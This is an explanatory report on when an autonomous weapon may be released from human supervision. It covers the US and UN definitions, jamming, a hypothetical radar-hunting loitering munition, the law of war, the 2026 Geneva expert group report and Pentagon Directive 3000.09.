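# Deciding when an autonomous weapon may use lethal force without supervision

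## What it means to release a weapon from supervision

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Examples include ship-defence guns that shoot down incoming missiles on their own and some drones that circle over an area and search it for radars or vehicles. A person still activates the weapon. Its overseer is the person, usually a commander or an operator, who decides how closely anyone will watch it afterwards. Supervision means that someone watches the weapon and can stop it in time to matter. The overseer releases the weapon from supervision by letting it select and attack targets when nobody can do this.

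The decision is hard mainly because it has to be made before the attack. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when or where, as Anews explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The overseer therefore has to judge the attack from what people know about the weapon, the place and the enemy.

### Two official definitions

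Most writers start from the US Department of Defense's definition. Its policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it, and an engagement is one attack by the weapon on one target. The definition also covers weapons that an operator can override, provided they need no further input to fire. The department uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons meant to attack only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

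Whether the operator or the weapon selects the targets depends on whether the target group is "specific". Under the department's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a particular model of tank is not. An operator who sends a weapon after the four tanks on a ridge has therefore selected the targets, while one who sends it after any tank of that model lets the weapon select them.

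The United Nations text comes from talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. An expert group there spent three years on what it calls lethal autonomous weapons systems. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, 2026). Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quote the group's characterisation of such a weapon as a system that can, without intervention by its operator, identify, select and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The text is not binding so far, and in November the Review Conference agreed only to continue the work for another two years.

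The most obvious difference between the US and UN definitions is lethality. The Pentagon's policy covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force, so an autonomous system that only jams enemy radios would fall under the US definition and probably outside the UN one. It is less clear how much else the UN wording excludes. Lundgren and Wood point out that an interceptor built to hit missiles is also "capable of" killing, since debris can fall on a town. The drafters did not want a narrow reading. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, on the September 2025 session, records a draft sentence that kept a system in the category even if its users could employ it without loss of life.

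The UN text also includes the verb "identify", which the US text lacks. The expert group dropped the word in May 2025 and restored it that December. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, argued against the word because identification is never wholly the machine's work. Before launch, people choose the criteria for a class of target, build the target profile (the software description of what the weapon is to attack) and set how close a match must be. A state could then claim that its weapon falls outside the category because its engineers did part of the identifying. A clause in the June 2026 draft guarded against that claim by keeping a weapon in the category even if humans have set the potential targets or their characteristics. The Pentagon defines target selection as the identification of a target for engagement,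 so the two texts seem to differ here more in wording than in scope.

The Pentagon also removed the word "human" before "operator" when it revised its 2012 definition (Human Rights Watch, 2023). This change has attracted more suspicion than it deserves. It alters little on its own, because the department still defines an operator as a person.

Neither definition is precise. Lundgren and Wood observe that the US definition, read literally, covers landmines and even combat dogs. The directive excludes landmines by a separate rule, and Lundgren and Wood would add "machine-based" to the definition to exclude animals.

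### Who is watching, and whether they can stop it

Armed forces often classify weapons by a person's role in the "loop" from sensing to firing. With a human in the loop, a person approves every attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon acts unwatched, or too fast or too far away for anyone to stop it. No US rule requires a human in the loop, as Michael Horowitz wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), although officials and commentators often cite one. Horowitz oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons.

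Militaries have for decades used weapons that fire without a person approving each shot. Horowitz told Jordan Schneider in the interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026) that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. One such weapon is the Phalanx, a large Gatling gun on warships. When more missiles are approaching the ship than the crew can handle, an operator switches the gun to an algorithm, which aims and fires at the incoming threats. The operator remains at hand and can, at least in principle, switch it back.

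Radar-seeking missiles have been flying without supervision for about as long. A pilot who believes that an enemy radar is in a certain place launches the missile, which flies a certain distance, turns on a seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody controls the missile after launch, and nothing in that sequence would reveal that the radar is on the roof of a school, a possibility Horowitz himself raises.

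Specialists disagree about how to classify this missile because they disagree about whether the pilot or the seeker selected the radar. Horowitz calls it semi-autonomous. US policy puts "fire and forget" weapons in that category when the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only the target the operator selected. Lundgren and Wood count anti-radiation missiles as autonomous under the same US definition. Under either classification, the missile is unsupervised after launch because nobody can call it off.

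Autonomy and supervision therefore vary separately, so an overseer learns little about whether a weapon is supervised from its label as autonomous or semi-autonomous. A Phalanx in automatic mode is autonomous, but a person supervises it. The Pentagon would classify some missiles as semi-autonomous even though no one can intervene once they are in flight.

The line between supervised and unsupervised weapons is also less sharp than the "loop" terms suggest. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) treats it as a difference of degree and gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its zone. A commander can turn the gun off, but whether that amounts to supervision depends on how quickly the commander can see a mistake coming. The Pentagon includes a similar condition in its definition of "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators must be able to end an engagement "before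 unacceptable levels of damage occur". That definition describes the weapon's design, and a weapon that meets it may still have no meaningful supervision when the link is slow or the operator is distracted.

The long service of these weapons is fair evidence that armed forces can use them in narrow roles, against objects that sensors can easily distinguish. It is much weaker evidence about newer munitions. Horowitz describes one that would fly to an area and use an image classifier to search for a Russian tank. The classifier would have to distinguish the tank from everything on the ground that looks a little like one, which is harder than detecting a radar by its transmissions.

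### Four decisions that look like one

People who argue about whether to "use" an autonomous weapon often run together four decisions, which different people may take years apart.

Fielding a weapon means making it available for operational use, as opposed to tests and exercises. In the United States, senior officials must approve this step for many autonomous weapons. Their decision covers a type of weapon across a range of uses over years.

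Assigning a weapon means choosing it for a particular task. At this stage, a commander sets limits on which targets it may engage, in what area, for how long, and how many times. A captain may have good reasons to leave an automatic gun on manual in a strait that many airliners fly over, even if the navy had equally good reasons to field it.

Activating an autonomous weapon means switching it on or launching it. This sometimes takes a second and follows hours of planning, but in other cases, as with the Phalanx, operators must decide urgently whether to activate the weapon.

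Releasing an autonomous weapon from supervision means letting it keep selecting and attacking targets when nobody can watch it or stop it in time. With a radar-seeking missile, one button press both activates the weapon and releases it from supervision, which may be why people rarely treat these as two decisions. With a ship's gun, the two can happen at different times. The operator activates the automatic mode and keeps watching, and supervision ends only when the attack moves too fast for the operator to keep up.

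Release is the easiest of the four decisions to make without noticing. Some Ukrainian attack drones carry software that takes over if jamming breaks the link in the last kilometre, so that the drone can continue to its target. The pilot decides nothing when the link fails, because someone already made the decision by building or choosing a drone that continues without contact instead of one that breaks off the attack. Whoever accepts such a setting has decided to release the weapon from supervision if the link fails.

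### Why speed and jamming end supervision

An attack can be too fast for an operator to supervise the weapon's response, even from the console. If missiles flying at 300 metres a second come into view 6 km from a ship, the crew has twenty seconds before they hit. If six arrive together and a person has to judge each one, that leaves just over three seconds per missile to read the display, question it, and act on any doubt. With systems such as the Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome, according to *Warfare*, a person's ability to monitor and react is far below the machine's. The operator can still shut the whole weapon down, but probably not in time to prevent one wrong shot.

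Jamming cuts the radio link in both directions, so the operator receives no picture from the weapon and cannot order it to stop. Horowitz says Russian jamming constantly affected the pilots of one-way attack drones in Ukraine. One remedy is to connect the drone to its operator with a fibre-optic cable that trails behind it for kilometres, but this fails if someone cuts the cable. Another is to let the drone operate autonomously over the last kilometre, which Horowitz calls an absolute necessity for forces fighting under heavy jamming.

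A designer can make a weapon abandon its attack when the link is lost, so jamming does not make release from supervision necessary. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its operator intended, US policy requires it to end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. Under jamming, it can only end the engagement. The overseer must therefore choose between an unsupervised attack and no attack. Abandoning the attack has a real drawback, since an enemy who learns that jamming reliably turns the weapons back will keep jamming. But this shows only that release would be useful. Whether it is justified depends a good deal on how much remains undecided when the link drops. A drone that loses contact a kilometre short of a vehicle its pilot has been following leaves far less to software than one that must search for half an hour and find its own target.

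### A radar hunt with no radio link

The harder of those two situations is a useful test case. The mission is hypothetical, but the weapon works as Sari describes the Harpy, a loitering munition made by the Israeli firm IAI. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it.

A commander wants to destroy the enemy's mobile air-defence radars before a flight of aircraft passes through. Nobody knows exactly where the radars are. The overseer can send one munition into a 10 km by 10 km area, set to search for 30 minutes. The munition listens for radar transmissions, compares what it detects with a stored library of hostile radar signatures, and dives at the radar if it finds a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the munition breaks off the dive. It can attack only once, because the attack destroys it.

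Enemy jamming covers the box, so the radio link works on the flight out but fails when the munition crosses the edge. The overseer can call the munition back until then, but afterward can no longer monitor or control it.

Before the munition is released, people have decided that active enemy air-defence radars are proper targets, compiled the target library, and set how close a match must be. They leave the choice of a particular radar to the munition, which searches an area of a hundred square kilometres. What is in that area will change during the search, since a radar truck or a bus driving at 40 km an hour can cross it from side to side in fifteen minutes.

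Before the munition reaches the edge, its overseer faces at least these questions:

- Is it lawful to attack a radar that no person has picked out, and who, if anyone, will consider the civilians near it at the moment of the dive?
- Has someone with the authority to do so approved this munition for this kind of mission, and is the release the overseer's to decide or a superior's?
- What else in the box, or on its way there, transmits like an enemy air-defence radar? Could friendly forces be using a similar set?
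- Does the task need the whole box and the full half hour, or would a smaller area and ten minutes do?
- How often did the munition pick the right transmitter in tests, and did anyone test it against decoys, in this terrain, under this sort of jamming?
- What would a fault look like on the flight out, while there is still time to turn the munition round?
- Once the link has gone, which problems can the munition detect by itself, and what does it do in the thirty-first minute if it has found nothing?
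- Does the overseer understand the munition well enough to answer any of this, or is the overseer tired, short of time, and inclined to trust it because it worked last week?

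## What the law requires before an attack

The overseer of the radar hunt must first decide whether it is lawful to attack a radar that no person has picked out. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the answer has to come from international humanitarian law, also called the law of war. Its rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to attacks with any weapon. The fullest version of these rules is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, but customary law also binds them to the core of the three rules.

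### What each rule obliges a person to know

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. An air-defence radar qualifies by its nature, while a bus qualifies only when troops are using it. A soldier who surrenders stops being a lawful target, even if still in uniform. The overseer therefore has to know that the target profile describes only lawful targets, that they will still be lawful when the weapon finds them, and that the weapon can distinguish them from anything else it is likely to encounter.

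The protocol also requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that a person, or a normally civilian object such as a house, is civilian. An autonomous weapon applies this presumption partly through its match threshold. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much doubt is acceptable, and the overseer should at least know the setting.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. There is no formula for this comparison. The overseer needs to estimate who will be near the radar when the warhead explodes and how much military advantage destroying the radar will bring at that moment. Both can change during a search. For example, destroying a radar that threatens a flight of aircraft brings much less advantage once the aircraft have left. The munition in the radar hunt can't estimate either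 one, because it detects only transmissions.

The rule on precautions requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm down, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. To meet this duty, the overseer has to know what alternatives exist, such as having a crewed aircraft find the radar first or delaying the strike until a road is empty. The duty to cancel is especially hard to meet with an unsupervised weapon because nobody can call off the attack after the communications link fails.

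### A lawful weapon and a lawful attack

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In this legal review, reviewers ask, among other things, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether a treaty specifically bans it. They work from specifications and test results, often years before anyone uses the weapon in combat.

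Passing the review does not make a particular attack lawful. An ordinary rifle would pass any review, but a soldier can still murder someone with it. This is easier to miss with an autonomous weapon because its reviewers also have to examine how it finds targets. If they conclude that a seeker reliably separates hostile radars from civilian ones, that conclusion holds only for the conditions they expected, though an overseer may take it as settling the question of distinction. The overseer still has to judge whether the search area resembles those conditions, and the reviewers could not have known who would be living beside the radar. If reviewers find that a weapon would be unlawful in all circumstances, however, no commander can use it lawfully.

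A review is also less useful the more the weapon on the launcher differs from the one the reviewers examined. Engineers can change how a weapon identifies targets by updating only its software. The UN expert group's drafts therefore included a second review for modifications that affect how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. According to the automatic transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), states disputed this clause in Geneva in September 2026. Ukraine defended it as a safeguard against misuse, and the United Kingdom wanted it to cover only changes with a "material" impact. A day later, the United States said it could not accept the clause. France afterwards listed the review of modified systems among the matters missing from the final report. An overseer should therefore ask which version of the software the reviewers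 saw.

Türkiye also objected to the clause on reviewing new weapons, because its wording came from Article 36 and Türkiye has not joined the protocol. Ukraine replied that membership is a poor guide to practice, since some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures and some states that have joined it have none.

The scope of the review is also in some doubt. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the definition in the final report could extend the duty to review well beyond the weapon. The definition covers weapons and components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. A sensor might then need its own review merely because it can send data to an autonomous weapon, and Sari doubts that the drafters clearly intended this.

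### Can a commander judge an attack at launch?

Michael Schmitt, then a professor at the US Naval War College, defended the legality of some autonomous attacks in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), a reply to campaigners who wanted a ban. Other military lawyers have argued along similar lines. Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

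1. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions fall on people, not on machines.
2. A person meets these duties by deciding reasonably on the information available at the time, even if the attack turns out badly.
3. Soldiers already decide before all the facts are in, as when they launch a cruise missile that will fly for an hour.
4. A commander who knows the weapon, the area and the enemy well enough can judge at launch that anything the weapon may attack within its limits will be a lawful target, at an acceptable cost to civilians.
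5. So a commander with this knowledge can lawfully launch a weapon that nobody will supervise.

Hardly anyone disputes that the duties fall on people. The critics insist on it, since they argue that a person must judge each attack and cannot do so in advance. The premise about reasonable decisions also has support from a 1948 case, in which a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, the devastation of northern Norway during a retreat. Rendulic had wrongly believed that Soviet forces were close behind, and the judges assessed his decision on the facts as they had appeared at the time.

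The comparison with existing weapons is weaker than it looks. A missile crew does not know everything that will happen during the flight, but it knows where the missile is going, so it can study that spot, count the houses around it, and choose an hour when few people are about. The overseer of the radar hunt knows only that the munition will dive at something within a hundred square kilometres.

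Critics base their main objection on this difference. A commander cannot assess a target or bystanders that nobody has seen yet. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the law of war, gives an example in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). An army uses a civilian bus to move troops, and the bus returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes. The commander was right to approve the bus as a target at launch, but the strike still kills passengers.

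Schmitt's side replies that its argument permits a launch only if the commander can foresee what the weapon will meet. This is possible in some places, and Schmitt pointed out that there may be no civilians around a tank formation deep in a desert or around warships far from shipping lanes. A commander can also restrict the weapon to targets whose status does not change, such as radars, and exclude buses.

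This answers the objection for empty places and unchanging targets, but not fully for places where civilians move about. The two sides also disagree about whether the "attack" a commander approves is the whole mission or the weapon's single dive at a target. Suppose a radar is equally likely to be at any of twenty sites. Nineteen are empty fields, and the last is next to a clinic, where a strike would kill thirty people. At launch, the expected toll is one and a half deaths. A commander might accept that toll to destroy an important radar but would refuse to kill thirty people. If the attack is the whole mission, the launch may be proportionate. If it is the single dive, the commander has approved a one-in-twenty chance of an attack that anyone watching would have called off.

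Lawyers have not settled which reading is right. The protocol does forbid bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single one, which suggests that one judgement cannot cover whatever area a commander chooses. As a precaution, a commander who knows about the clinic should remove that site from the search area, but this protects only civilians whose location someone knows in advance.

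The two sides disagree similarly about the duty to cancel an attack. Defenders can argue that a commander must act only on what becomes apparent, and that nothing becomes apparent when nobody is watching. Critics can answer that the commander caused this by choosing a weapon that nobody could recall. The critics' argument seems stronger, because the law also obliges attackers to choose means that reduce civilian harm. If a supervised weapon could feasibly have done the job, the commander needs a good reason for having used one that could not be stopped, but this requirement does not ban such weapons.

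So the argument for judging at launch is sound if its condition about knowledge is met, and whether it applies to a particular attack depends almost entirely on that condition. The condition is plausibly met for a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles in open sea, but it is not met for a weapon that searches a town for vehicles with a military shape. The radar hunt lies in between, because the overseer can be fairly confident about the target but knows much less about the people near it.

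### The December 2025 draft as a list of checks

The UN expert group (GGE on LAWS) tried to spell out what such knowledge and limits should consist of. Its *Rolling text* (2025) is the 18 December 2025 version of a draft that the group's chair revised between sessions. The draft is not binding, and the group agreed its wording only provisionally, but an overseer could turn it into questions to ask about the radar hunt.

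- Can the people responsible anticipate the weapon's effects and limit them? The draft would prohibit use if they cannot do so to the extent that humanitarian law requires. In the radar hunt, the overseer can foresee the size of the explosion and the kind of object at its centre, but not the place.
- Has someone limited the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements? This is the easiest check, because the overseer can read the settings. The munition can attack only once, so one limit comes with the design. The draft gives no figures, however, and a box of one square kilometre counts as bounded just as a box of a hundred does.
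- Can someone deactivate the weapon in time, or will it destroy or disable itself? The draft joins these options with "and/or". A munition that nobody can recall would therefore pass if it destroyed itself at the end of its half hour. That would stop it from lingering, but it would do nothing about a wrong dive in the twelfth minute.
- Could the weapon significantly change its own mission parameters without a person stepping in, for instance by learning during the flight? Engineers can confirm that the target library and the match threshold stay fixed after launch. The hard word is "significantly". Flying round a storm presumably does not count, and accepting a looser match after twenty minutes without a target surely should.
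- Does the weapon stay within a defined perimeter and attack only military objects? The overseer can confirm that the software contains a boundary. Whether the munition still respects it when jamming disturbs its navigation is a question for testers.

The draft also called on states to ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations, in particular the effects of the weapon identifying, selecting and engaging targets. It did not specify when the person must do this, so both sides of the dispute over judging at launch could accept the sentence. That may help explain why it stayed in the text so long.

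### What the states changed in September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) at the end of its last session. Human Rights Watch complained that states had removed all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The terms were a recent addition, though many delegations valued them highly. None of them appears in the December 2025 draft, but the ICRC's working paper shows that the July 2026 draft contained all four.

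These terms come from engineering. Reliability is how often a system does what it is meant to do under stated conditions, and predictability is how well a person can foresee what it will do in a particular situation. A system is explainable if people can understand why it produced an output, and traceable if they can reconstruct afterwards how it produced that output.

Several governments wanted the words "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" removed or softened. Israel said it was unclear what standards they set or how they related to compliance with the law, and singled out "traceable". The United States preferred to delete the clause, and said that keeping it would take a good deal more work. It also complained more broadly that the measures on testing and bias were not clearly linked to their purpose, which was compliance. Türkiye asked only for a qualifier such as "reasonably",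 because nobody can guarantee that a learning system or a human operator will be perfectly predictable. The United Kingdom noted that none of the three terms has a distinct legal meaning. It suggested keeping "explainable" and dropping "traceable", but the chair's next draft kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable".

Supporters of the words thought better drafting could solve these problems. Pakistan said it was not seeking absolute predictability and would accept a qualifier, but it did not see how anyone could be held accountable for a weapon whose behaviour nobody could trace. Switzerland raised the hard question of how a state could comply with humanitarian law, for example in estimating collateral damage, if it could not predict what its weapon would do. The objection that the words lacked a legal standard was fair, but a speaker from Nottingham University had offered the group a definition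 of each one, and adding one adverb would have addressed Türkiye's worry.

The deletion does not change the legal duties. The protocol already bans attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, and according to the group's chair, the final report still includes a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. But the deletion removed an agreed list of the properties that would show whether they can, so an overseer who asks a manufacturer for evidence of predictability can no longer cite the UN text as the reason.

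Other safeguards were removed from the report. Human Rights Watch notes that it no longer refers to design and development or to ethical considerations, and that it now covers only humanitarian law instead of international law as a whole. France regretted the absence of any limit on a weapon changing its own mission parameters. That limit seems to have been removed very late, since the United Nations transcript of 4 September shows that Türkiye was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters on the last afternoon. The chair had already dropped a paragraph against making or stockpiling weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to the United Nations record, he explained that some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties.

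In the draft of 3 September, the chair added "as feasible" to the paragraph on what people should consider when they exercise judgement. Sri Lanka objected that this would turn a legal duty into an operational preference, and that in intense fighting a force could call human monitoring unfeasible and let the software run unsupervised. The worry is reasonable, because overseers lose control when fighting is fast or signals are jammed.

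Before adoption, the chair stated on the record that whether a system meets the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do, not the purpose it was designed for. He also read "specific group of targets" much as the Pentagon does. Under that reading, the munition in the radar hunt counts as autonomous because its overseer names only a class of target.

### Whether existing law is enough

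The ICRC wants new binding rules, starting with two prohibitions. The first would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. The ICRC regards this largely as a way to implement the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The second would go beyond existing law by banning autonomous weapons aimed at people, including any weapon that a person's presence or approach can trigger. All other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, which would allow the radar hunt but rule out the bus.

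The ICRC's case against weapons aimed at people rests mainly on a judgement in its December 2025 position paper, repeated in August 2026, that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations. The risk extends beyond civilians to wounded or surrendering soldiers, who are also protected but may look to a sensor much like soldiers who are still fighting. The ICRC adds that armed groups might acquire the weapons, and that police forces might adopt them although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort.

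The ICRC's argument is strongest when applied to soldiers trying to surrender. A defender of existing law could reply that many lawful weapons pose a "significant risk", and that a commander can keep civilians out of some places, such as a fenced and mined border strip. That reply addresses the danger to civilians but does little for a soldier who walks up to the fence with raised hands.

Russia thinks no new restrictions are needed. The week after the report's adoption, Russia told the other states that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that it saw no convincing case for preventive bans. It expects such weapons to reduce the harm of war. It accepts that humans must keep control, but wants each state to decide how.

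The US position is close to this in practice, though the reasoning differs. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that both governments prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. In the drafting sessions, the American delegates focused on legal accuracy and would accept "must" only in sentences that restated an existing obligation. They also opposed Russian-backed wording that humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used", because some of that law's rules, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons, depend on the technology.

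The three rules of attack already cover every release of an autonomous weapon, and a commander who launches one blindly into a city breaks them. In that respect, the claim that existing law is enough is right. But the United States itself listed how the existing rules apply to these weapons among the group's unfinished business. Until states agree on that, two careful lawyers can disagree about whether the overseer may launch in the same radar hunt.

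The Seventh Review Conference took up the question in November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About a hundred countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. Diplomats quoted in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) said that some formal sessions had been cancelled because of Russia's objections over procedure.

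The compromise, reached on the last day, gives the expert group two years, until 2028, to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, A News reported. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions seem fair, because the states agreed for the first time to write an instrument but have not agreed to make it binding. In the meantime, an overseer has to apply the three rules of attack and any conditions their own government adds.

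## Who may approve a system, and on what conditions

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, sets out some of the most detailed conditions any country has published. It mainly governs how a weapon enters service and does not require a senior official to approve each attack. The overseer of the radar hunt may therefore have a fully approved munition and still have to decide whether to send it that day.

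### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary of defense for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's second-ranking military officer), and the under secretary for research and engineering. Before the armed forces field the weapon, the first two must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

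The US Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again firing only at equipment;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

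An exempt weapon still needs testing, a legal review and approval through the ordinary purchasing process. A Phalanx defending its own ship against missiles fits the second group. A sentry gun that fired at people would not fit, even if it guarded a base under constant supervision. The munition in the radar hunt would need senior review because it searches for targets and nobody supervises it inside the jammed area.

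The exemptions depend on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon, so a weapon can lose its exemption without any change to its hardware. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exempt groups. For example, a captain would need the senior officials' approval to use a ship's automatic gun against vehicles ashore, even if it had performed well against missiles.

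In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review, and the directive sets no time limit on a waiver. Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon to use waivers sparingly and to open its reviews to public view. Under a provision drafted in Congress and summarised by ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the defense secretary must notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give its rationale and expected duration.

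Outsiders can check very little of this. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to name any weapon that had gone through the process. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was still largely silent three years later. An overseer inside the armed forces can presumably ask to see the approval itself, and should, because what it covers matters as much as whether it was granted.

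### What the officials must verify

The officials use one list before development, covering designs and plans, and another before fielding, mostly covering what the builders have demonstrated or put in place.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its interfaces, procedures and training allow this |
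| Time and area | The weapon is designed to finish engagements within the intended limits, or else to stop or ask the operator | No separate item |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for the risks to them | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes in the environment, data inputs and use |
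| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour |
| Operators | No separate item | Operators and commanders have and use adequate training and procedures, and trained operators can readily understand the interface |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |
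| AI, if the weapon uses it | Plans exist for following the Pentagon's AI ethics principles | Its use will follow those principles |

The fielding list has no separate item for bystanders, so risks to them are considered mainly in the tests and the legal review. Neither list contains a number. In the glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. This is reasonable, since only a weapon that never fires carries no risk, but it leaves the officials to decide what is acceptable. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so figures may exist for particular weapons, and an overseer should ask for them.

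The requirements for interfaces are more concrete. For example, the display must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs, give feedback on the weapon's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An overseer can check these at the console in an afternoon. But the directive does not require a working link throughout a mission, so a munition could still qualify even if it stops reporting its status when jammed.

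The armed services must also certify that operators have been trained in the weapon's capabilities, the tactics and procedures for using it, and the exercise of judgement over the use of force. This certification is better evidence that operators attended the training than that they understood it. The services must review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy, including how an enemy might exploit them.

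### Is the 2023 directive still in force?

The current text dates from January 2023. That revision lengthened it from 15 pages to 24, mainly by adding clarifications, ethical principles, and a flowchart and working group to guide officials through the process. Specialists told Breaking Defense that the revision imposed no major new limits on developers.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive again and required it to review the policy every year. No reliable report of a new version had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. An overseer should still check for a newer one before relying on it.

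The memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Operators cannot do this when jamming cuts their link to a munition. The Pentagon could answer that the munition's design allows control whenever the link works, but under that reading the requirement would barely constrain the weapons that most need it.

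Gallego (2026), a US senator from Arizona, questioned whether 90 days left enough time to analyse the risks. In his letter, he also asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. His worry about the deadline is fair, though a short deadline matters less if the Pentagon keeps the existing lists and mainly changes how fast officials work through them.

The memorandum also addresses whether a manufacturer may withhold approval. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, after it rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which troops depend, or prevent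 its use, without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule is reasonable because a supplier that could switch off a weapon during a battle would endanger the people using it. But the supplier may also know the software's weaknesses best, so reviewers can treat its warnings as evidence without giving it a veto.

### Human judgement or human control

The directive's central standard is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define this phrase, but American delegates told the UN expert group in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level differs between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. They also distinguished judgement about using force from manual control of a machine.

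Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition. Article 36, a British advocacy group named after the treaty article on legal review, brought it into the debate in 2013. Most definitions require a person who understands the weapon and the setting, can foresee the effects of an attack, and can intervene in time. Under some definitions, tight limits on where and for how long the weapon operates can partly substitute for the ability to intervene.

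In the radar hunt, a launch can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose the overseer studies the box, consults the intelligence staff, shortens the search to ten minutes and launches. That could well count as an appropriate level of judgement, but it would not satisfy a strict version of meaningful human control, because the overseer can do nothing once the munition crosses the edge of the jamming.

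The American wording usefully emphasizes the quality of a decision. An operator who must approve a shot every three seconds controls each shot but has little time to judge whether to fire. A captain who checks the airliner routes and decides an hour earlier to put the gun in automatic mode has less control, but may have exercised much better judgement.

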